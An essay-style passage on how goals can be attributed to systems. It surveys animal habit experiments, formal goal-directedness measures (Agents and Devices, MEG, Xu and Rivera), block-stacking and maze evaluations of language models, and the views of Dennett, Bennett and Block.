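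To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money, so that the devalued outcome became a loss. They trained 55 people for one day and 52 for three. The length of training again made no difference, but most people now pressed less for the devalued outcome. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions, and habit-like pressing was more common where the devaluation had been less effective. The same was true when they reanalysed the two earlier data sets. They had predicted that everyone would fall into a single, goal-directed group, but a small second group remained. Even so, this is good evidence that the earlier experiments had counted some goal-directed people as habitual. *Kicking the habit* (2018) had already raised a similar doubt about other versions of the test, because people who seemed to be acting out of habit knew which outcomes their actions led to.

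Molinero and colleagues found that contingency degradation doesn't detect the formation of habits in people either. Many researchers now suspect that people do form habits but override them when they have time to think. In some experiments, the same people have responded out of habit when rushed and according to their goals when given longer. But *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, published in August 2026, reports that under time pressure, devaluation gave different results from a test in which people have to relearn their responses.

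In all of this work, the experimenters had to name a goal before they could test for it. This is fairly easy with rats, because we know that hungry animals want food. Naming the goal first also excludes most contrived targets. If someone claims that the rat was aiming to make exactly the presses it made, the supposed goal is the behaviour itself, so there is no separate outcome to devalue or to disconnect from the pressing. But a devaluation test can give evidence only against the outcome that the experimenter devalued. A person who presses for popcorn to take home will keep pressing when she is full, and the experimenter will mistake this for a habit.

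## Formal measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour

Dennett required that a goal add predictive power, but he gave no way to calculate how much it adds. Several groups of computer scientists have since proposed ways to do this. They disagree mainly about which alternative to compare the goal with and how to exclude contrived goals, and either choice can change the result for the same behaviour.

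### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg describe a system in two ways. A *device* is a rule that gives an output, or a probability for each possible output, after any series of inputs. An *agent* chooses its outputs to maximize a utility function, and we describe it by stating that function. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way, as "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" or as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent. "It wants to win at Go" is very short, while a mechanical description of the network that proposes its moves would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

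The observer begins by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Both terms on the right are averages. P(behaviour | agent) averages the probability of the behaviour under each goal the observer is willing to consider, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand, and P(behaviour | device) does the same for rules. If there are four equally plausible goals and only one of them fits, the average can't be much more than a quarter of the probability that goal alone gives the behaviour. The averaging therefore already penalises choosing the goal afterwards, so the observer doesn't have to work out a separate penalty.

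When there are infinitely many possible goals, Orseau and his co-authors suggest a *simplicity prior*, which gives a goal that takes *n* bits to describe a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so a goal that is only a long list of moves starts with almost no weight. They weight rules the same way.

Description length alone is a weak way to separate agents from devices. A program that works out the best move for any given goal is itself a rule linking inputs to outputs, so adding a goal to it produces a device that does whatever the agent would do. However long we watch, this device's description is longer than the agent's only by the length of the program. One remedy is to penalise each description for its running time as well. But the agent's planning time is not counted, so the penalty falls on the devices, and almost everything may start to look like an agent. The paper suggests correcting for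 this by counting each bit of the goal twice, which is an ad hoc fix because the theory gives no reason for the factor to be two.

### Six paths on a grid

The experiments are much simpler than the theory. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenters chose its moves and calculated how well each description predicted them.

The agent description has four possible goals, one for each balloon. It assumes that the triangle usually takes one of the best steps towards its balloon but sometimes takes another, and it averages over every possible error rate. For example, if the triangle takes 20 steps and each is the single best step towards its balloon, the path has a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/21, or about 1 in 84. Guessing uniformly at each step would give the path a probability of 1 in 4<sup>20</sup>.

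The device description uses only the contents of the cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. There are 24 combinations of these, so there are about 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> rules that assign one move to each. The first time a combination comes up, the description gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. The second time, it gives the move the triangle made before a probability of 2/5, and if the triangle repeats that move, the probability rises to 1/2 the third time. The description therefore adjusts to the triangle's habits, but it predicts the first move in each new combination no better than chance.

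Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of a path's probability, so a lower score means a better prediction. Scores are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
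| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The probabilities of 1.00 and 0.00 are rounded. On the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. The roundabout path took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the blue balloon is so hard to reach by accident that the agent description still predicted the path better.

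On the fifth path the triangle turns away from one balloon and heads for another. An agent description that must keep one goal throughout has a length of 92.1 nats, and the device description is much shorter. The agent description becomes shorter than the device description only if the goal can change along the way. Each change lengthens the description, which guards against contrived targets, since a new goal for every step would fit any path. At the twentieth step, a switch adds about 4.4 nats, and knowing the goal saves at most 1.4 nats per move, so a goal that lasts only two or three steps does not shorten the description.

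For the random path, giving every move a probability of 1/4 produces a log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 steps, which is lower than the loss under either description. The formula doesn't include this third possibility, so it divides all the probability between an agent and a device, though both predict worse than uniform guessing. An 8% probability of being an agent only means that the agent description predicted slightly worse than the device description.

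The results also depend on the lists of candidates. "It wants to avoid walls" sounds like a fair description of the fourth path, but it wasn't one of the four goals, so the probability of 0.00 is evidence only against the balloons as goals. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" would probably still fit better, because it predicts which of the many ways of avoiding walls the triangle will use. The experimenters had also excluded contrived goals by hand, so the trials didn't test the simplicity prior.

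### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A goal alone doesn't tell us how someone who pursues it imperfectly will behave. Orseau and his co-authors dealt with this by assuming a particular pattern of errors. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to assume as little as possible, and their measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Entropy is a measure of how random a choice is, and it is highest when every option is equally likely. To calculate MEG, the observer goes through four steps:

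1. Pick out the system's decisions and the outcomes that its goal might be about, and write down a utility function for those outcomes.
2. Take every level of average utility that some policy could reach, and for each level find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level.
3. From this collection, choose the policy that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score of someone who guesses uniformly.

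The score of a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. As a formula, where *p* runs over the policies from the second step and *n* is the number of options in each decision,

MEG = max<sub>*p*</sub> E[ Σ ( ln *p*(decision | situation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

The sum covers all the system's decisions, and the average (E) is over what the system really does.

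Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse can see which side it is on, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. If the utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Many policies reach 0.6. A mouse that always got the cheese on the right, and got it 60% of the time on the left, would also succeed 80% of the time overall. But a preference for the right has nothing to do with wanting cheese. The most random policy that reaches 0.6 goes to the cheese 80% of the time on each side, and so it adds no such preference. In general, the most random policies for this goal have the form

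*p*(go to the cheese) = e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>)

where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse might as well toss a coin. If β is ln 2, or about 0.69, it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and as β grows without limit it always goes there.

For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the policy with β = ln 2 gives the best prediction. It scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a uniform guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice probability 1 and scores 0, so the mouse's MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options.

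A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the measure shows how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident, and they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. If the cheese is worth 2 instead of 1, a β half as large gives the same predictions. More decisions allow a higher score, since each one is another chance to gather evidence. A system that makes 20 decisions with four options each can score up to 27.7, so a score of 5 might be high for one task and low for another.

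An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search a whole class of them and keep the one with the highest score. For the cheese, only three differ in any way that matters: one favours getting it, one favours missing it and one is indifferent. The paper proves that if the mouse's behaviour affects its chances of surviving the winter only through whether it gets the cheese, the resulting score for the cheese must be at least as high as the one for survival. The measure therefore can't show whether the mouse ultimately wants the cheese or wants it only as a means of survival.

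### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row. Three times in ten, wind pushes it an extra square up. It gets +10 for being on the goal square, −10 for the cliff and −1 anywhere else. They scored each policy against this real reward and against the best goal that a small neural network could find, where the network could assign any value to any square.

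In one experiment, they took policies that usually chose the best move and made them choose at random more and more often.

| Rate of random moves | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

When behaviour is nearly random, both scores fall almost to zero, as they should, because even a free search through goals finds none that predicts it. But in the first row the fitted goal scores more than ten times as high as the reward that the policy was made to pursue. This is probably partly because of the cliff. A policy that walks along the edge and sometimes slips may get no more reward than a sloppier policy that keeps its distance, so the most random policy with the same reward behaves quite differently from the one on the edge. Whatever the reason, a low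 score for one goal is poor evidence that the system has no goal.

In the other experiment, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and then four, and scored a policy that was optimal for each version. The scores for the real reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The decline makes sense, since we learn less from seeing a policy succeed when more policies do well at the task, but this doesn't explain the small rise at the end.

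The score for the best goal found hardly changed, at 34.3, 32.1, 33.6 and 35.4. Even when four squares counted as goals, the optimal policy went to the nearest ones, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its behaviour better. With a single goal square, the best goal found scored slightly lower than the real reward. This can happen only because the network isn't certain to find the best goal, so its result is a lower bound.

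### Keeping out contrived goals

A measure that accepted "exactly these moves" as a goal would give every deterministic system a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by allowing goals to concern only the effects of a system's actions. The alternative they mention is to penalize complex goals, as the simplicity prior does.

The restriction handles the robot that only twitches. Its twitches are actions, so a utility function that ranks them is inadmissible. If they don't affect any of the outcomes in the observer's list, the robot scores zero, because a system can't score above zero for a goal it can't influence. The score doesn't depend on the length of the goal's description, so nobody can raise it by inventing a language in which the contrived goal has a short description.

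But actions often leave a record. If the robot twitches on wet sand, the marks are an effect of its actions, so the goal "leave exactly these marks" is admissible and can score as high as "make exactly these twitches" would have done. A penalty for complexity would count against this goal, since describing the marks takes about as many bits as describing the twitches. The paper acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables, and gives the example that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

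The two measures also differ on Dennett's lectern. Its goal, to stay at the centre of the civilized world, is short enough to avoid a complexity penalty. By the formula in *Agents and Devices*, a system with only one possible output is perfectly predictable whether it is treated as an agent or as a device, so the probability that the lectern is an agent stays at its starting value of 50%. MEG gives the lectern zero, because a uniform guess over one option is always right and no goal can improve on it.

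The search for an unknown utility function seems to need both defences: excluding the system's actions from the goal, and correcting for the choice among many possible goals. An observer who lets a network assign values to forty squares has done the first but not the second. He should either subtract a penalty for that choice from the goal's score or score the goal on new runs.

### Chance as the only rival

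Dennett objected that we could already predict the lectern without attributing a goal to it. The same objection applies to systems with many options. The last step in calculating MEG is to subtract the score of someone who knows nothing about the system. To meet Dennett's objection, we would have to subtract the score of the best description that leaves out goals instead.

The mouse that always gets the cheese on the right but only 60% of the time on the left has an MEG of 0.19. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides has the same MEG, because the goal of getting cheese does not predict any difference between the sides. A rival rule could be "when the cheese is on the right, go right; when it is on the left, go left six times in ten". This rule is certain and correct on the half of trials where the cheese is on the right, and its average score on the other half is −0.67. Its overall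 score is −0.34, which is 0.36 better than a uniform guess. Against this rule, the goal's leverage is 0.19 − 0.36, or about −0.16 using unrounded figures, so the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour better than chance but worse than a rule that mentions no goal.

| Mouse | Goal's gain over chance | Rule's gain over chance | Goal's gain over the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
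| 80% on both sides | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 100% on the right, 60% on the left | 0.19 | 0.36 | −0.16 |

Even for the perfect mouse, attributing a goal has no advantage over stating a rule. With only two situations, the rule "go to the side where the cheese is" covers everything the mouse does, just as one rule covered everything Bennett's simplest sea creature did. An iron bead that always rolls to whichever side has a magnet would also score 0.69. Attributing a goal can have an advantage only when there are so many situations that listing the right response to each takes longer than naming the goal.

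MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG only as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and they accept that the score can change when conditions change. *Agents and Devices* is closer to Dennett's approach because it compares the agent description with a mechanical one, though its devices can react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. A richer set of devices would make it harder for the agent description to come out ahead, and the formula does not specify how rich the set should be.

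### How many goals would a policy serve?

All of these calculations test particular goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead tests whether a policy looks like the product of pursuing any goal at all. It compares drawing a policy at random with drawing a reward function at random and then taking a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. A policy's score is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way.

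Suppose a system has 100 possible policies, so a random draw picks each one 1% of the time. If a policy is optimal for 5% of random reward functions, its score is 5. If it is optimal for only 0.1%, its score is 0.1. This gives a new answer to the objection that every policy is optimal for some goal. The objection is correct, but some policies are optimal for many more goals than others, and a policy that is optimal for only a few contrived goals gets a low score.

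Xu and Rivera also try a stricter version in which the random rewards are *sparse*, meaning that only some of the possible moves earn a reward. A sparse reward function is shorter to describe than one that assigns a value to every move, so sparsity serves the same purpose as the penalty on description length used elsewhere. Sparsity also favours policies that look ahead, since the reward may be several steps away.

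Because counting all the reward functions is impossible in practice, researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into kinds. Half of the policies it is trained on are random and half are optimized. If the classifier gives a policy a probability *q* of being optimized, the policy's score is *q*/(1 − *q*), so a probability of 80% gives a score of 4.

In their main test, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial worlds. Each had ten states and four actions, and in every state at least one action left the system where it was. The clearest sign of an optimized policy was that it rarely stayed put, followed by its ability to reach more states, and then by how many steps it took before repeating itself. A neural network was no better at telling the policies apart than a simple statistical formula. Xu and Rivera connect these features with power-seeking because other researchers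 have shown that optimal policies tend to keep more options open.

This classifier would correctly give a low score to the lectern, which stays put. But it would also give a low score to a cat that stays put because it wants to sleep on a warm chair. A score averaged over random goals measures whether behaviour is typical of goal pursuit, and an animal with an unusual goal may behave atypically.

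Xu and Rivera then tried to extend the idea to Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on mathematics problems with a correction for every token (a word or word fragment) in the answer. Other copies received corrections for only one or ten randomly chosen tokens, which they treated as the counterpart of a sparse reward. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could tell the copies apart. It also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems, rating the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token copies and then those corrected on every token. This early demonstration on one small model shows that the training method leaves traces inside a model. It does not show that the sparsely trained copies pursued goals, since nobody tested whether a goal predicted their behaviour.

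They also noticed a problem with using random policies as the rival. An optimized policy may be so easy to tell from a random one that every score is either nearly zero or enormously high, which makes the scores a poor measure of how goal-directed a policy is. They propose using a series of rivals, each slightly more goal-directed than the last. For instance, the rival could be a policy that is optimal for a dense random reward, to test whether a sparse reward explains the behaviour any better.

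### Ability and effort in language models

The 80% mouse gets a low score from MEG, but there are at least two reasons why it might miss the cheese. It might not care much. Or it might be short-sighted, and go wherever it thinks the cheese is but be right only four times in five. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these cases by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

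GD = (actual result − result of acting at random) / (result with full use of abilities − result of acting at random)

A mouse that chooses at random gets the cheese 50% of the time. If the short-sighted mouse succeeds 80% of the time and can't do better, its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5), or 1. A mouse with perfect sight that also succeeds 80% of the time scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score below zero means the system did worse than it would have by acting at random.

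To apply this to language models, Everitt and colleagues gave them tasks with simulated blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but every reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. There were four tasks:

- Build the highest possible tower out of two blocks, after measuring as many blocks as necessary.
- Given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
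- Build those towers, although one action in five goes wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

The experimenters estimated each model's abilities by giving it parts of the task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that made errors of this size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest, running 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. In an invented example, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated model averages 17.25 cm and the real one averages 16.5 cm. The real model's score is its gain over random stacking divided by the simulated model's gain, which is 1.5/2.25, or about 0.67.

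Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task and each of its parts, using three, four or five blocks. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring, but the margin was too small to be sure. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first stage of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then built a poor tower from the single readings.

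One rival explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task in a single conversation. The models usually did better than when they had to organize the same task themselves, so length can't be the whole explanation, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did get worse in some long conversations. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to order, but they were no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. This lowered their scores, which shows that the score doesn't just measure skill.

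The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so a model's score on one task partly predicts its rank on another. The order was also similar on a test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up, though the Gemini models were exceptions. Encouragement had less effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

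Because the experimenters state the goal before the model acts, nobody can fit it to the behaviour afterwards, but the score concerns only this goal. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A low score could come from a model that consistently pursues brevity. The method also assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. All eight models are now several generations old, and the experimenters had to leave out the models of the time that reasoned at length before answering, because they kept inventing the results of their own actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the method than about current systems.

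### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also used grids, testing GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model could see the whole grid as text and had to reach a marked square one step at a time. It tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from no inner walls to a full maze.

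The goal predicted the model's moves well. With no walls, every move was one of the best available. In full mazes 66.6% were, which is well above chance, because a maze without loops has only one best move at each point and a uniform random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Accuracy also fell as the grids grew, from 97.3% on the smallest to 78.7% on the largest.

The experimenters then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant difference. A habit such as drifting right and down would have failed on the changed grids, so the result counts against explanations of that kind.

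Arghal and colleagues' most informative test used a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. Someone who predicted its moves only from the goal in its instructions would have missed these detours. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. That is a guess, but one could test it with other objects that matter in games and are useless in the maze.

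The same team also tried to find out how the model represented the grid. They trained a small network, or *probe*, to decode the contents of each cell from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal in about the right area but spread each of them over several cells. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one.

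This is a promising way to test the attribution of a false belief. Normally, an observer who says that a system took a wrong turn because it misjudged where the goal was has only the wrong turn as evidence. The probe provides separate evidence about the supposed belief. But the figure needs a baseline, because two of the four moves are often equally good on open ground, so many mistakes would count as good moves even on an arbitrary wrong map.

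The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real one. An observer who followed Dennett's rule and assumed that the model's beliefs were true would therefore have done better than one who used the probe. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each smeared decoded position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates makes it easier for any move to count as optimal, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

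It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe found. When the experimenters altered the model's internal activity so that it placed the goal or the model on another square, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. Changing a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had read the map, had no effect.

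## Simple and mindless systems that pass the test

We can also predict some things well by attributing goals to them, even though hardly anyone would say they have goals. An electrician once told Dennett how he had worked out a way to protect an underground water pump from lightning. He said that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground" but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so he would protect the pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning.

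This advice passes the test of new conditions. Someone who learned it at one pump could go to a farm he had never seen, find a tall metal mast with a thick cable running into wet soil, and predict that lightning would strike the mast before the shed beside it. He would usually be right, and the goal he attributed to the lightning would be short and fixed in advance.

### Three goals and their rivals

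A marble released anywhere inside a smooth bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if someone nudges it. An observer who named "the bottom" as the marble's target after ten releases would correctly predict the next thousand. The marble fits the definition of an optimizer, and so does a thermostat. Someone who says the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees can predict when it will turn on the heating in a frost, in a heatwave or with a window open.

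The behaviour attributed to each of these goals also has a short explanation that doesn't mention goals. Lightning grows in steps, roughly towards where the electric field just ahead of it is strongest. The marble rolls downhill and loses energy to friction until it stops. The metal strip in the thermostat bends as it cools, closing a contact.

The goal and the rule about the strip usually give the same predictions. Suppose an observer checks the thermostat once a minute for 100 minutes of unfamiliar weather. If he treats "on" and "off" as equally likely each time, he needs 100 bits to record the readings. If he first uses five bits to specify which of 32 settings the dial is at, he can predict every reading from either the goal or the rule. Either one takes 95 fewer bits than guessing, so the goal has no advantage over the rule, as *Agents and Devices* would lead us to expect.

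We learn more from conditions in which the two descriptions disagree.

| Change | Goal alone predicts | Rival predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a dent into the side of the bowl | The marble goes on to the bottom | A slow marble stops in the dent | It stops in the dent |
| Hold a candle under the thermostat in a cold room | Heating on | Heating off | Heating off |
| Put a far better conductor several hundred metres from the mast | Lightning passes over the mast to reach it | Lightning above the mast strikes the mast | It usually strikes the mast |

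The goal-based explanation does worse each time, but its defender can add a false belief, saying that the marble mistook the dent for the bottom, that the thermostat thought the room was warm, or that the lightning was tricked. The defender could have set the thermostat's belief in advance, with the rule that it believes the room is as warm as its strip. But the explanation would then predict that the heating comes on when the strip is cold, as the rival explanation does, so the desire adds nothing to the prediction.

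Bennett explains what would justify attributing a mistake. Suppose an animal that catches flies sometimes snaps up a windblown scrap of bark. If it has other ways of catching flies, and passes up all its other chances to eat bark, we have grounds for saying that it mistook the scrap for a fly. The marble does nothing else involving the bottom of the bowl that could show its goal was the bottom and not the dent.

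The physical descriptions also predict things that the goals don't. If the bowl is part of a sphere of 20 cm radius, a small marble rolling near the bottom will swing back and forth about once a second. Nobody could work that out from the goal of being at the bottom. In all three cases, the goal has a great deal of predictive leverage over chance but none over a good physical description.

### The bottom of Dennett's scale

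Dennett accepted that the intentional strategy works a little even on clams, and on apple trees, some varieties of which are more "cautious about concluding that it is spring". He expected attempts to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat that way to go on forever, unless somebody ended them by decree. In Dennett (1994), *Get Real*, he stressed that one successful prediction counts for little. We can generate as many predictions as we like about people, and most will do far better than chance, whereas with a marble we can only repeat the same prediction.

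On this view the thermostat is at the bottom of a continuous scale. Dennett first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then removes most of their content because the thermostat has no concept of a room or a boiler. We can say only that it believes some A is too F or too G, and does K when it wants A to be more F. The same device, connected to other parts, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

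Dennett then improves the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal changes. If the original could do 1,000 jobs, and each new sense or skill suited only a tenth of the jobs that remained, three additions would leave one. At some point we can say that its beliefs are about heat and about this room, because we can't think of anywhere else it would work.

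Dennett credits McCarthy with a comparison to code-breaking. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, a three-letter message could mean "cat" or "dog", but a message of a few dozen letters will usually have only one sensible reading. A simple thermostat moved to a water tank carries on as before, while a richer one would detect the change and adjust to it. Dennett saw "no magic moment" between the simplest thermostat and a person.

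The shrinking list of jobs is a good account of how we can tell *which* goal a system has, but a less convincing account of whether it has one. A lock that only one key in a million will open fits a very specific niche, and adding more pins makes the niche narrower, but nobody thinks this brings the lock closer to wanting anything. Dennett's additions seem to bring the thermostat closer because they also give it several ways of detecting that the room is cold and several ways of warming it.

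### Many means to one end

Bennett requires this variety, since his unity condition rules out a goal wherever a single mechanism covers every episode. He thinks an ordinary vending machine lacks even the basic form of a goal-seeker, which does something because that thing brings about a certain result. The machine's goal can't be to take in coins, for example, because nothing it does gets coins into it. The thermostat has this basic form, but it fails the unity condition because a single mechanism links its one sign of cold to its one remedy. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, and adds that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

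The marble is ruled out too, because gravity and the shape of the bowl explain every path it takes. Lightning is a harder case. A single rule about the electric field covers every step it takes to the ground, but its routes through trees, chimneys, masts and pipes seem to have only their destination in common. The laws of physics also cover everything a dog does, but they don't provide a short rule linking each sight or smell to a movement.

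Dennett's improved thermostat does much better, although a critic could still write a rule for it: "if any of these signs appears, use the first available remedy on this list". The rule would take only a little longer to state than the goal. But if someone leaves a paraffin stove in the room, anyone who thinks that the device wants to keep people warm, and that it can find out what stoves do, will expect it to use the stove. The critic can't predict this from his rule until he adds the stove to the list.

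Bennett asks what entitles us to predict a new means like this. His example is an animal that we have seen run, swim, climb and kill to get food, and that now has to dig. The fact that it has run for food doesn't obviously make it more likely to dig. He gives two possible reasons for expecting it to. Evolution may have equipped the animal with many ways of getting food, because they all helped its ancestors to eat. Or the animal may be able to learn which movements bring food, in which case it has probably tried digging when we weren't watching. Neither reason applies to a marble or a bolt of lightning. The plain thermostat has a designer, but he gave it only one mechanism. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat will just keep its contact closed, while the householder will light a fire or put on a jumper.

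So Dennett and Bennett agree about the improved thermostat but differ over the plain one. Dennett is right that no particular addition turns a device without goals into one with them. Some devices can still have none, just as a man with no hair is bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Attributing goals to the marble, the plain thermostat or lightning predicts their behavior no better than a simple mechanical explanation does, which is a good reason to say that they have no goals at all.

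### A machine that looks up its replies

Bennett's condition excludes systems that do too little, but not a system that does everything a person would do, using a method that seems to involve no thought. Ned Block described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

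Suppose the test lasts an hour. The number of conversations that can be typed in that time is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the second party's replies are sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might choose the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it types.

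He then extends the idea from conversation to all behaviour. A Martian could still be intelligent if its eyes sent its brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list what a robot should do after each one.

If this robot imitates a woman who wants a cup of tea, "she wants tea" will predict what it does when the kettle is broken, when the cups are in another cupboard and when a neighbour offers her coffee. The observer can invent conditions that nobody has tried, but the programmers have already listed them. The gerrymandered target on the grid failed at the eleventh run because its list ended, whereas the robot's list doesn't end within the time allowed. The goal also has enormous leverage, because the only mechanical description available is the list itself. The robot even satisfies the unity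 condition, because all its movements have in common is that they are ways of getting tea.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He illustrates this with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other. The man copies the first grandmaster's move against the second, then the second's reply against the first, and so on. His moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. *Behaviorism and psychologism* resists Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine is disqualified by its linguistic behaviour, not by the process inside it. For example, its conversation would show that it doesn't know the news. Block replies that the programmers could imitate an intelligent person who has been on a desert island for 25 years.

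### Combinatorial explosion

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word English sentences and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 sentences then has 10<sup>1500</sup> possibilities, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A smaller version of the machine stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's 50 sentences add possibilities, but that still leaves 10<sup>750</sup>. By the judge's sixth sentence, the list would have more entries than there are atoms. The robot would need even more storage. A single picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots can take about 10<sup>3010</sup> forms, so the robot couldn't store a response to every possible first view of the kitchen.

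*There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) works out how long a test a memorizing machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and communicating information. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the result as no more than a few seconds.

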